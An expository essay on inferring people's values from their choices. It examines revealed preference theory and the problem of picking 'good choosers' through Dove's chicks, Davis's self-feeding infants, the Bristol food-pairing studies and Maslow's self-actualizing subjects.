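# Inferring What People Value from Their Choices: Who Counts as a Good Chooser?

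## What a choice can and cannot show about values

Inferring values from choices means working out what people care about by watching what they do, either instead of asking them or to check their answers. Economists do this with shopping records, nutrition researchers with what animals and children eat, and developers of artificial intelligence with users' clicks and ratings. The method is attractive because the people being observed, rather than the observer, seem to decide what matters. But people sometimes choose badly, and their bad choices are poor evidence of what is worth choosing. Observers often respond by watching only people who are healthy, informed or competent, whom the psychologist Abraham Maslow called "good choosers". A good chooser, in this sense, is someone whose choices an observer takes as evidence of what is worth choosing while discounting other people's. The good choosers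 an observer selects make up the reference group.

### The four ingredients of a choice

Suppose an employer offers each member of staff either an extra week of paid holiday or an extra week's pay, and Ana takes the holiday. The natural reading is that she values a week of rest above a week's pay, but an observer who sees only her form can't rule out other explanations. She may want the money more but wrongly believe that tax will take most of it. She may want the money and know the tax rules, but tick the wrong box while rushing to meet the deadline. Or she may have preferred every Friday afternoon off, which the employer did not offer, and chosen the holiday as the closest option. Her choice depends on what she values, what she believes, how well she acts on both, and the menu of options available to her.

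Economists usually explain a choice by three things, which *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, lists as constraints, beliefs and preferences. Competence is not among them because the standard model assumes that people always take whatever they rank highest among the options they believe they have. A preference then covers everything that moves a person apart from beliefs and constraints, so Ana's haste becomes either part of her preference or a random error. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from behavioural science that explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation, and it puts knowledge and willpower under capability. Sorting good choosers from bad ones requires something like capability, for which the economists' model has almost no room.

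### Revealed preference and consistency

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of the consumer on purchases alone, because the empiricist philosophy influential at the time made talk of subjective preferences look unscientific. On his account, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket she bought. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices, without asking the chooser.

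Such a ranking exists only if the choices are consistent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper reveals a preference for basket x over basket y on one occasion, she must not reveal a preference for y over x on another. For example, suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she buys four apples and one loaf for 6. One apple and two loaves would have cost her 5, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more apples. On Tuesday apples still cost 1 but loaves cost 4, and she buys one apple and two loaves for 9. Monday's basket would have cost 8, so she has now revealed the opposite preference, which violates the axiom. If Monday's basket had cost more than she could afford on Tuesday, the same purchase would not have violated it.

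Later economists extended the test. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out longer cycles in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the realistic case in which the observer has only a finite list of purchases. Write *p*ᵗ for the prices on occasion *t* and *x*ᵗ for the basket bought. The shopper directly reveals a preference for *x*ᵗ over any basket *x* that cost no more at those prices, that is, whenever *p*ᵗ·*x*ᵗ ≥ *p*ᵗ·*x*. The list passes Afriat's test if, whenever *x*ᵗ ranks above *x*ˢ directly or through a chain of such comparisons, *x*ᵗ was not strictly cheaper than *x*ˢ on the day she bought *x*ˢ. Afriat proved that a list passes exactly when some utility function fits it. A utility function here gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the shopper ranks higher. (The theorem excludes functions on which no small change to a basket could improve it, since a function that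 gave every basket the same number would fit any list at all.)

The numbers represent only an order, so passing the test doesn't show that the choices were good for the person who made them. Hausman's chapter describes a man who would rather eat mouse droppings than carrots. Under the model, this preference is a fault only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. The chapter also discusses Romeo, who takes poison believing that Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would have preferred death to life with Juliet, and his choices would count as consistent because he never chooses again.

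Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects revealed preference theory outright and answers a defence of it by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma would describe a mistaken person as choosing from the options he believes he has. Romeo believes Juliet is dead, so a living Juliet is not among his options, and his choice fits his preferences. But the observer must then find out what Romeo believed, and cannot tell that from his behaviour in the tomb.

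The economist Amartya Sen made a more general complaint in 1977, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reprints. Economists, he wrote, expect one ranking to describe a person's choices, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and sum up his idea of what should be done. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", however consistent his choices. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) goes further, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without appealing to something outside them, such as aims or norms. In his best-known example, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells, a guest leaves the last apple on the table because she does not want to look greedy. She would take one if there were two. Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though her aims are the same in both cases.

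Someone who declines the last apple but takes one of two can be counted as consistent if "the last apple" and "one apple of two" are different options. But an observer who can split options freely can make anyone's choices look consistent. Suppose that Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. His cycle disappears if x when the alternative is y counts as a different option from x when the alternative is z. Hausman's chapter points out that preventing this requires a substantive rule about which differences between options make it rational to prefer one to the other, and the philosopher John Broome has proposed one. The observer therefore has to make the kind of judgement that revealed preference was meant to avoid before applying even the consistency test.

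Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people, because well-being may depend on the options a person had as well as the one she took. For example, someone may choose candy over an apple but be happier when only the apple is available, because the candy tempts her. Letting her choose between the two menus in advance may not reveal this, since she may refuse to remove the candy because doing so would make her feel weak. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives a similar example, in which Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she privately wishes that somebody else would make the decision and give her all the money. No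 choice of hers can directly reveal this wish, because any choice she makes leaves her responsible for the outcome.

Kőszegi and Rabin do not think this ruins ordinary economics. They say it is often accurate enough to assume that people choose rationally and that the menu makes no difference to their well-being. But both assumptions still come from outside the choice data. Looking for more competent people would not solve the problem in Norma's case, because Norma makes no mistake.

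### From mistakes to good choosers

When people make mistakes, an observer can sometimes correct for them. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) imagine a woman who bets on coin flips. Before she has seen any flips, she prefers a lottery that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. This is sensible, because with a fair coin the first lottery pays $105 on average and the second pays $102.50. After three heads in a row she switches to the second lottery, and after three tails she leans towards heads in the same way. She seems to believe that the other side is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

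Suppose that after three heads, she prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who assumes her beliefs are correct sees her turning down extra fruit. An observer who knows about her fallacy can infer that she expects tails and would rather have four oranges than five apples, a preference this choice reveals only because of her mistake.

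This inference assumes that her liking for money has nothing to do with coin flips. Without that assumption, she may simply enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, in which case she makes no mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin think this theory is worse because it doesn't help predict what she will do in new situations, but her choices do not refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in 2018. According to Franklin and colleagues, they showed that we cannot infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from observation without normative assumptions.

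Correcting each person's mistakes one by one requires a theory of every mistake, so leaving out the people who make them looks much easier. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a survey by the economist Douglas Bernheim, describes economists' ways of handling inconsistent choices as a hodgepodge. One of these is to label particular kinds of choice as mistakes, but deciding which to label is hard. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, discusses cases in which an apparently irrelevant feature of the situation changes what a person chooses. The choices conflict, but it is not obvious which is correct, or even what "correct" means.

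Giordano and colleagues, whose study Kőszegi and Rabin describe, asked long-term heroin addicts to put a money value on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Satiated addicts valued it significantly less than deprived addicts did, although both groups were pricing the same dose for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underrate a craving they do not currently feel. On that view, the deprived addicts are better informed. But an observer might equally hold that a good chooser is free of craving, and rely on the satiated addicts' choices instead.

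Whether to discount bad choosers depends on why choices deserve attention. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, lists three reasons that economists have given: choices reveal preferences that people want satisfied, they are a good proxy for well-being, or they are simply worth respecting. Discounting bad choosers makes most sense if choices are a proxy for well-being, because it may improve the proxy. If choices are worth respecting as such, it is hard to see why the badly informed should lose their say. Ferreira proposes sorting choices rather than choosers, giving most weight to those that people would want themselves to repeat at the time of the evaluation.

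### One hundred people and two tests

In the invented example of Ana's workplace, one hundred people fill in the form. Sixty choose the holiday (option A) and forty choose the pay (option B). The employer wants to know which is really worth more to staff and distrusts the raw count. One manager proposes listening only to people who can correctly work out what each option is worth after tax. Another would listen only to those who say, a month later, that they would make the same choice again.

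| Group | People | Chose A (holiday) | Chose B (pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Pass the tax test | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Would choose the same again | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Pass both tests | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Seventy per cent of the people who understand the tax want pay, and eighty per cent of the people who stand by their choice want holiday. If the employer counts only those who do both, sixteen people remain, and they are evenly split. Both tests are reasonable, and the employer could not decide between them by collecting more data of the same kind.

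A normative standard separates the managers. Such a standard is a rule about what ought to count as healthy, rational, informed or good. It is a description to say that 28 of the 40 chose pay, but a normative claim to say that the choices of these 40 should be considered and those of the other 60 should not. Everyday words often combine description and evaluation. In an example from Hausman's chapter, calling Margaret Thatcher shrewd both states a fact about her and compliments her. "Competent" works in much the same way.

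The tax test is an epistemic standard because it concerns what the chooser knows and how well she reasons. Asking people again after a month is a rough prudential standard, since it helps identify choices that turn out well for the chooser. A moral standard would concern whether she treated other people rightly, and a manager who held one might discount the choices of those who took the holiday knowing that an exhausted colleague would have to cover for them. The same person can meet one standard and fail another. Somebody who fully understands the dangers of tobacco may still smoke. A person who gives her savings to a friend may act rightly towards him but leave herself worse off.

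Asking for "rational" choosers does not settle which standard applies. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey that also covers economics, philosophy and psychology, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) find no single definition of rationality that serves every purpose. They separate epistemic rationality, which concerns reasoning, from practical rationality, which concerns action. An epistemic standard also requires value judgements, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how many of them a person must know. Theorists often require that preferences be formed with full information, calm reflection and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues note that wanting one's preferences formed that way is itself a preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

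### Circular, value-laden and arbitrary selection

Suppose a third manager thinks sensible people put their finances first. He counts everyone who took the pay as competent, then announces that competent staff prefer pay. This is circular selection, because he picked the choosers by the same choices he reports as his finding. The circularity would be harder to spot if he had used a questionnaire on "responsible attitudes" in which most of the questions were about saving money, but the result would have been nearly as certain. A useful check is whether the selection could have produced the opposite answer.

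Selecting the people who stand by their choice when asked again a month later is not circular, because they might have turned out to favour pay. The selection is still value-laden, because it rests on the judgement that a choice people stand by is better evidence than one they regret. Only readers who share that judgement have reason to accept the conclusion about the staff. A value-laden selection can therefore yield evidence, provided the investigator states and defends the value judgement, but a circular selection yields none, even if the value behind it is sound.

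Arbitrary selection fails for a different reason. If the employer listened only to people whose surnames begin with A to M, she would not be rigging the result, and she would probably find a split close to the original sixty to forty. But she would have no grounds for calling these people better choosers than the rest. Reasonable tests often have an arbitrary part too, such as asking again after a month rather than a year.

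Three questions therefore apply to any study that relies on good choosers: how the investigator picked them, what she inferred from their choices, and whether another defensible standard would have given different values. The second question matters because "these people chose pay" is a much narrower claim than "pay is better for everyone". In Ana's workplace, another standard would have given different values, so a manager who reports that competent staff prefer pay should also say that he judged competence by whether they got the tax right.

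## Chicks and infants choosing their own food

Food choices are unusually easy to judge because an observer can weigh and examine the chooser afterwards. In the early twentieth century, agricultural scientists began offering animals several foods at once and letting them mix their own diets, a method called cafeteria feeding. *Micronutrients and food choice* (Brunstrom and Schatzker, 2022) cites early experiments in which chickens, pigs and rats that chose their own food developed as well as animals on formulated feed, and sometimes better. Many experts doubted that animals could choose their own diets well, including one who wrote in 1906 that an old cow's judgement was about as good as that of a child with a sweet tooth.

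### Dove's chicks

W. F. Dove asked whether some animals choose better than others. In a 1935 study in the *American Naturalist*, he let Rhode Island Red chicks choose their own food and repeatedly regrouped them by how fast they grew. He then fed the fastest growers' diet to random groups of chicks. These chicks grew faster than the average chick that chose its own food, but more slowly than the fastest growers.

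Without this last step, Dove could not have known whether the diet caused the growth, because chicks that grow fast for some other reason may need different food. If that were the explanation, the same diet should have done little for ordinary chicks, but it helped them. The gap that remained may exist because the best growers inherited faster growth or needed a slightly different diet from other birds. Some of them had probably also been lucky, as some top performers in any group are, and other chicks would not get that luck by eating the same food.

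Maslow took the phrases "good choosers" and "bad choosers" from Dove's study and later applied the idea to human values. In his retelling of the experiment in *Memorandum on Enlightened Management*, the superior chickens had healthier feathers and combs, laid more and better eggs, ranked higher in the pecking order and chose a better diet. When the inferior chickens had to eat that diet, they improved in all these respects and went "about 50 percent of the way up".

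Dove gave the diet to random groups rather than to inferior birds, and this affects what "50 percent" means. Suppose that over some period the best chicks gain 140 grams, the average chick 100 and the worst 60, and that a random group on the best growers' diet gains 120. That gain is halfway from the average to the best, but three-quarters of the way from the worst to the best. Maslow also describes the superior birds as superior in everything, whereas Dove sorted his chicks by growth. If the same birds came top on every measure, an observer could use any of those measures to pick the good choosers, but if they came top only on growth, the choice of measure might matter a great deal.

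Even so, few experiments could support the idea of a good chooser better than Dove's. He picked out the good choosers by weight, which he could measure without knowing what each chick had eaten, so his selection was not circular. He then fed the diet they had chosen to other birds. This test could have failed, because those birds might have grown no faster on it.

Dove still needed a reason to treat fast growth as the mark of a good chooser. Farmers have an obvious reason, since they sell chickens by weight, but their interests differ from the bird's. Vickers (1929), in *Does Biddy Know More About Feeding Than We Do?*, told poultry keepers that new feeding results from Massachusetts might save them "a lot of time, labor and worry". Breeders have since taken the farmer's aims much further. *The influence of the selection of macronutrients coupled with dietary energy density* describes modern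 broilers, chickens raised for meat, as strongly selected for growth, efficient use of feed and breast-meat yield.

Fast growth doesn't always go with good health in such birds. *Genotype by feeding regimen interactions in growth selected chickens* reports an experiment that mildly restricted the feed of broilers between 7 and 27 days of age. Compared with birds that ate as much as they liked, the restricted birds had less fat, stronger antibody responses and better survival, and by day 56 they weighed about the same. An observer who cares about survival therefore can't assume that the fastest growers are the ones to copy. But the experiment varied how much the birds ate, not which foods they chose, so it doesn't show that Dove picked the wrong chicks.

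### Davis's infants

Clara Davis, a paediatrician in Chicago, tried cafeteria feeding on human infants in the 1920s. Doctors at the time prescribed children's meals precisely. L. Emmett Holt, for example, held that a child must have the same formula in the same amounts at the same time each day (Hektoen International, 2024). Many children responded by refusing to eat. Alan Brown, a prominent paediatrician in Toronto, advised mothers to starve such children until they accepted the approved meals. Davis suspected that the children's appetites were a better guide than the doctors.

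Davis persuaded widows and unmarried teenage mothers who could not support their babies to place them in a nursery she had set up for the experiment. Fifteen infants eventually took part, starting at between six and eleven months old. She wanted children of this age because they had never tasted ordinary adult food or picked up older people's ideas about it. Like Dove, she was selective about her choosers, but she selected them for inexperience rather than results.

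The infants chose from 33 foods, including bone marrow, brains, liver, turnips and spinach, as well as more familiar fruit, vegetables, grains, eggs and meat. Slate notes that the foods included no sweets, fizzy drinks, ice cream or prepared foods. According to *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, which describes the first three infants, a nurse could fill a spoon only after the child had reached for a dish or pointed to it. She then fed him only if he opened his mouth, and she made no comment.

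Staff wrote down everything the children ate or spilled, producing at least 36,000 daily food records. They also recorded height, weight and bowel movements, X-rayed the children's bones and took blood samples. Two boys took part the longest, for four and a half years. Other children left much sooner, some because their parents' fortunes had improved, according to Gizmodo.

Davis reported that each of the fifteen children ate a different diet, and that none chose the diet doctors thought proper, which was cereal and milk with a little fruit, egg and meat. Many had arrived malnourished, yet all became and remained healthy. She concluded that children must have "some innate, automatic mechanism" for balancing the thirty or more nutrients they need.

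Nobody can now check this conclusion properly. A paper from 1928 includes figures, but only for the first three infants. Davis's main paper, which she read to the Canadian Medical Association in 1939, summarises the whole experiment without tables, charts or a breakdown by child. The food records have disappeared, and someone probably threw them away after she died in 1959.

Davis pointed out a more basic difficulty in 1939, when she told her audience that the experiment contained "a trick", because adults had chosen the 33 foods, all generally thought to be healthy. The children must have made mistakes, she said, but with such a list their mistakes were "too trivial and too easily compensated for" to matter. She advised that adults decide which foods to offer and children decide how much of each to eat. Benjamin Spock later passed this advice on to millions of parents in his childcare guide,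 with the same condition that the foods be natural and unrefined.

The children may therefore have been healthy because they chose well, or because the menu made it hard to choose badly. One way to separate these explanations would be to calculate what a child picking dishes at random would have eaten, though that would require the lost records. If such a child would also have thrived, the children's health is little evidence of good judgement.

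The menu did leave some room for serious error. A child who ate only meat, fish and eggs would have risked scurvy, and one who ate only fruit and vegetables would eventually have run short of vitamin B12. But a child could avoid these extremes without a sense for nutrients. People tire of a food they have just eaten while still enjoying others, which psychologists call sensory-specific satiety, and on Davis's menu this might have been enough to keep a child's diet sufficiently varied.

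Later research on children's appetites shows how easily chance can be mistaken for good judgement. In *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake*, Birch, Johnson and colleagues (1991) measured everything that 15 children aged two to five ate on six days. Each child's energy intake varied by an average of 33.6 per cent at individual meals, but by only 10.4 per cent from day to day. They concluded that children make up for a large meal by eating less at the next one.

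Hanley and Hutcheon (2010) objected that a total usually varies less, relative to its size, than its parts do, even when the parts vary independently. If six meals of equal average size each vary independently by 33.6 per cent, the day's total varies by 33.6/√6, or about 13.7 per cent. This effect alone can therefore explain most of the apparent self-control.

### Galef's case against the wisdom of the body

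The psychologist Bennett Galef reviewed the history of cafeteria experiments in *A Contrarian View of the Wisdom of the Body* (1991). Contrary to the usual reading of them, he argued that well-fed animals cannot reliably put together an adequate diet from a range of foods, and that animals lacking a nutrient cannot reliably pick out the one adequate food among several deficient ones. He made an exception for sodium and perhaps another for phosphorus.

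Sodium is a special case because animals can taste it. Alanazi, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior*, explain that most micronutrients (vitamins and minerals) have no known specific taste receptor. An animal that needs one of these nutrients must learn which flavours it tends to feel better after eating, and this learning can fail. By 1933, Harris and colleagues had found ways to mislead rats, such as offering too many foods or unpredictably changing which flavour went with which nutrient. The rats became short of vitamins even though an adequate food was available.

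Past experience can mislead animals too. *Cafeteria-Type Feeding of Chickens Indicates a Preference for Insect (Tenebrio molitor) Larvae* reports that chickens given a free choice of food ate 80 to 90 per cent corn for the first two days, possibly because it resembled their previous feed. In the first week they gained about a third less weight than expected from the comparison group. Later they switched mainly to protein-rich mealworms, so an observer would have judged them worse choosers after one week than after a longer period. Young (1949) found that rats' food preferences were generally very stable, but he could alter them by controlling what the rats ate beforehand.

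Alanazi and colleagues do not accept that such failures refute the wisdom of the body. They think the misled rats show the limits of a real ability, and that those limits may matter more now that shops sell so many foods with so many flavours. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks animals have no such ability. But Galef claimed that animals cannot choose well *reliably*, and an ability that fails when there are too many foods or the flavours change is not reliable. Fred Provenza, a leading defender of nutritional wisdom, also attaches conditions. He writes in Scientific American's *Animals Can Help Us Rediscover Our Nutritional Wisdom* that a healthy body knows how to eat well "given wholesome choices and proper social models".

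### The Bristol study

Repeating Davis's experiment today would be unethical. Jeffrey Brunstrom, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and the journalist Mark Schatzker instead showed adults pictures of food. In their first study, 45 staff and students saw two pairs of foods at a time and picked the pair they would rather have in a meal. The foods were apples, bananas, blackberries, carrots, celery and cucumber. These make 21 pairs, including double helpings of the same food, and each person made 210 choices to compare every pair with every other.

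Brunstrom and Schatzker gave each pair two scores. Suppose that one food supplies *a*ᵢ per cent of the recommended daily amount of micronutrient *i*, and the other supplies *b*ᵢ per cent. The scores, summed over 21 micronutrients, are:

- total micronutrients = Σ min(100, *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)
- complementarity = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The total is capped at 100 because the body has little use for more than it needs. Complementarity is meant to be high when each food supplies what the other lacks, and it is zero for a double helping of the same food.

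People chose a mixed pair over a double helping 57.4 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer pairs with higher totals and higher complementarity, even after Brunstrom and Schatzker allowed for the foods' calories per gram. Both tendencies remained when the researchers left out the double helpings, so a simple taste for variety does not explain them.

However, a taste for carrots might explain some of the result. According to the study's table, 100 grams of carrots supply 276 per cent of the daily amount of vitamin A, while none of the other five foods supplies more than 9 per cent. Because of this vitamin alone, every pair that includes carrots has a complementarity score above 260 on the definition above, while no other pair reaches 130. In this study, then, preferring complementary pairs is almost the same as preferring pairs that include carrots.

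The second study partly answers this worry. It used six new foods and 83 people, who also rated how much they liked each food and how rich in vitamins and minerals they thought it was. Complementarity still predicted their choices after Brunstrom and Schatzker controlled for these ratings. With the same controls, total micronutrients predicted choices only when Brunstrom and Schatzker left out the double helpings. Liking had by far the largest effect, with an average weight of 2.30, compared with 0.49 for complementarity.

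The failure of the total matters because complementarity is an imperfect measure of a good meal. Imagine that there are only two micronutrients. Pairing a food that supplies 50 per cent of each with one that supplies 10 per cent of each gives a complementarity score of 80. Replacing the poorer food with one that supplies 40 per cent of each makes the meal more nutritious but lowers the score to 20.

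In a third analysis, Brunstrom and Schatzker used food diaries from a UK national survey. They took meals with two components, such as steak and chips, and randomly swapped the components among each person's meals. The swapped meals were about 3 per cent less complementary than the real ones. They were also more likely to supply too much of the same nutrient from both components. On average, 698 swapped meals passed the 100 per cent threshold, compared with 565 real meals.

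Davis's lost records might have allowed this kind of comparison with random choice. But random swapping also breaks up familiar dishes. The university's announcement, Bristol BRC's *New research shows humans possess surprising nutritional intelligence*, gives fish and chips as an example of a good combination, and people in Britain eat the two together because the dish is traditional. Brunstrom and Schatzker accept that people may be drawing on a cuisine developed over generations. If so, the good chooser is a culture rather than a person, and someone could eat well by following custom without sensing anything about nutrients.

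In the announcement, Brunstrom credits people with "a discerning intelligence" about nutritious food. The paper makes a weaker claim. It describes the tendency as subtle, reports that micronutrients explain little of the variation in choices, and notes that some other property of the foods could be responsible. The study also did not test whether people who lack a nutrient choose more of it, as they should if their bodies guide them to what they need. Alanazi and colleagues, who include Brunstrom and Schatzker, know of no quantitative experiment on this in humans since before the Second World War, except on sodium. The Bristol study is therefore modest evidence that people's choices are better than random, and it does little to weaken Galef's argument about reliability.

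### Who sets the menu

Davis had planned a further experiment in which children would choose between natural and processed foods, but the Depression ended her funding. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues published a similar experiment with adults. Twenty people lived in a research clinic for four weeks. They spent two weeks on a menu of ultraprocessed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, but people ate 508 more calories a day from the ultraprocessed menu. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that menu and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one.

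Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed these data to see which parts of each meal people ate. Excluding drinks, people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed menu but took in fewer calories, largely because they filled up on fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues think people gave up calories to get more micronutrients. This explanation is tentative, since they proposed it after the trial and tested it on only twenty people. The evidence that the menu affected intake is much stronger, because the same people ate from both menus.

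It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to learn from good choosers. An observer who saw these twenty people eat from only one menu might have judged them good choosers if it was the unprocessed menu and bad choosers if it was the ultraprocessed one. Replacing them with more competent people might have changed the results on both menus, but the observer still would not have known which menu to use. BakeryandSnacks' *Food industry guilty of turning our ‘sophisticated nutritional wisdom’ against us* (2022) quotes a similar response to the Bristol study from a commentator, Aboaba, who argued that people mostly eat what is available and affordable, and that bad diets do not result simply from bad individual choices.

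The experimenter's choice of which foods to offer therefore partly determines the result. Davis offered only foods judged to be wholesome, and her results cannot support that judgement because she did not test the alternatives. Similarly, Dove's fastest-growing chicks may have found the best mixture of the feeds he gave them, but a feed he left out might have been better still.

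## Maslow's self-actualizing people

Maslow hoped to study human values the way Dove had studied chicken feed, by finding the healthiest people and learning what they choose. He called these people self-actualizing because he thought they made full use of their talents and capacities. He wrote in *Toward a Psychology of Health* that if his assumptions about human nature proved true, they would promise "a scientific ethics, a natural value system" and a final court of appeal on right and wrong.

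Maslow published a study of self-actualizing people in 1950 and developed the argument in a 1959 paper, "Psychological Data and Value Theory". In it, he argued that only healthy people's choices reveal much about what is good for the human species in the long run. He thought a neurotic person's choices mostly show what keeps the neurosis stable.

### From healthy choosers to human values

Maslow never set the argument out step by step, but Underwood (1975), in *Freedom and Dignity in A. H. Maslow's Philosophy of the Person*, reconstructs it from his scattered writings. In numbered form, it comes to this:

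1. Some people are psychologically healthier than others, and an observer can tell which they are.
2. Under good conditions, healthy people choose what is good for them.
3. Healthy people share a human nature with everyone else, so what is good for them is good for people in general.
4. Therefore, what healthy people choose under good conditions shows what is good for the human species.

The argument assumes that an observer can recognise health without first deciding what people ought to value, which philosophers dispute. The step from healthy people to everyone else is also doubtful, partly because Maslow himself concluded that the topmost part of a self-actualizing person's values is "entirely unique and idiosyncratic" (quoted in Frame, 1996, *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs Revisited*). If so, the argument can establish only the values that such people have in common, and the rest of us can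 learn little about our own values from their highest ones.

Dove tested the corresponding step by feeding the best growers' diet to other chicks. In his writing on management, Maslow similarly proposed that companies direct their less effective supervisors to lead in the way the more effective ones freely choose. Underwood thinks Maslow would have expected the weaker supervisors to prefer the new method once they had tried it. If they didn't, Maslow could accept their choice as evidence against his argument, or he could protect the argument by saying that the conditions had been wrong or that the choice wasn't free.

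### How Maslow picked his subjects

Maslow chose the subjects of his 1950 study, *Self-Actualizing People*, using a negative and a positive criterion. The negative criterion excluded anyone with a neurosis, a psychosis, a psychopathic personality or strong tendencies towards them. He used Rorschach inkblot tests where possible, but they were better at detecting hidden illness than at identifying healthy people. The positive criterion was evidence that a person was making full use of her abilities. This implied that she had satisfied, or in a few cases overcome, her basic needs for safety, belonging, love, respect, self-respect and knowledge. Maslow wrote that all his subjects felt safe, loved and respected, and had worked out where they stood on philosophy, religion and values.

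Maslow applied these criteria more than once. He started from the everyday idea of a healthy person, corrected it, and used it to pick one group high in the quality and another low in it. Early on he had to relax the standard, because no living person met the everyday idea. After studying both groups, he revised the definition and used it to reselect his subjects, keeping some, dropping some and adding others. He repeated these steps in the hope of turning a vague folk idea into a scientific one.

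Even so, very few people qualified. According to Frame, Maslow screened 3,000 college students and found one usable subject. *Self-Actualization Myths* (Compton, 2018) adds that Maslow regarded one or two dozen others as possible future subjects. He eventually concluded that young people in his society perhaps could not be self-actualizing in the way his older subjects were. He had also hoped to use characters from novels and plays, but found none suitable.

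Maslow listed twelve people as full cases. Four were contemporaries, whom he did not name. Two were historical figures he felt fairly sure about, Thomas Jefferson and Abraham Lincoln "in his last years". The other six were "highly probable" public and historical figures, including Albert Einstein, Eleanor Roosevelt, the social reformer Jane Addams, the psychologist William James and the philosopher Spinoza. Maslow also studied five contemporaries and seven historical figures who fell somewhat short, including Walt Whitman, Beethoven and Freud. His possible cases included Goethe, the socialist Eugene Debs, the medical missionary Albert Schweitzer and sixteen younger people. He kept revising the list, and by the 1970 edition of his book *Motivation and Personality* he had moved Schweitzer up to the highly probable cases.

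Maslow's argument needs a record of what healthy people choose under good conditions, but his research didn't provide one. When he told potential subjects about the research, they froze up, laughed it off or broke off the relationship. He therefore studied everyone indirectly, "almost surreptitiously", and never ran a free-choice experiment like Davis's. Eight of the twelve full cases were public or historical figures, and some of them made their best-known choices in terrible conditions, as Lincoln did during the Civil War.

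### Findings that were already in the criteria

Maslow later said that the research began as an attempt to understand two teachers he loved and admired, the anthropologist Ruth Benedict and the psychologist Max Wertheimer. This origin invites an objection, and the psychologist M. Brewster Smith gave the main statement of it in 1973. Smith argued that Maslow had selected his subjects according to his own values, so the traits he reported describe his idea of a fully human person and are not discoveries about human beings. Someone who admired conquerors could follow the same steps with Napoleon and Alexander the Great and report that healthy people love glory.

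The objection applies to some of Maslow's findings more than others:

| What Maslow reported about his subjects | Was it in the criteria? |
|---|---|
| They feel little needless guilt, shame or anxiety | Yes: he excluded neurotic people and looked for self-respect |
| They act from a wish to grow, not to fill a lack | Yes: they had satisfied their basic needs and were using their talents fully |
| They care about large ethical and philosophical questions | Yes: they had worked out their views on such questions |
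| They are not afraid of the unknown | Largely: they felt safe and unanxious |
| They judge people and events more accurately | No |
| They like privacy and can seem cold | No |
| They dislike hostile jokes | No |
| Some of them have mystical experiences | No |

Maslow comes close to describing the circle himself in the case of large questions. One of the main signs he originally worked with was "bigness", meaning freedom from triviality and pettiness. He then reported that self-actualizing people seem to be above small things, and explained this by their interest in broad ethical and philosophical questions.

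The subjects' liking for privacy looks more like a discovery. Maslow found them so detached that ordinary people often took them for snobbish, unfriendly or even hostile. Someone who knew only that they were "loved and loving" would probably expect them to be warm and sociable. If Maslow had described only what he admired, he might have left this detachment out, although a scholar may well admire people who like being alone.

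A finding that was not among the original selection criteria can become circular if the investigator later adds it to them. Maslow says that the dislike of hostile jokes was a very early finding and common to all his subjects. If he had begun with 20 people, 14 of whom disliked such jokes, his procedure would have allowed him to decide that this dislike was part of being healthy and to replace the other six with people who shared it. The figure would then have risen from 70 to 100 per cent without any change in anyone's sense of humour.

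Repeated revision is not a fault in itself. Underwood describes how Maslow used the same method to study dominance in monkeys. He began with an intuition about which monkeys were dominant, then recorded how often dominant and subordinate animals did particular things. Some behaviours he had expected to go with dominance did not, so he dropped them or treated them as peripheral. He could check his first impressions of the monkeys against the counts, but in the 1950 study he relied mostly on his impressions of people he had picked himself.

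Maslow's claim that his subjects judged accurately is more promising, because later events can show who was right. He reports, from what he calls an informal experiment, that their predictions seemed to be correct more often than other people's, because wishes and fears distorted them less. He argues from this that if neurotic people are "cognitively wrong", then statements of fact and statements of value merge, and researchers could in principle test values as they test facts. But accuracy is a standard only for beliefs, and someone who predicts an election correctly may still want the wrong candidate to win.

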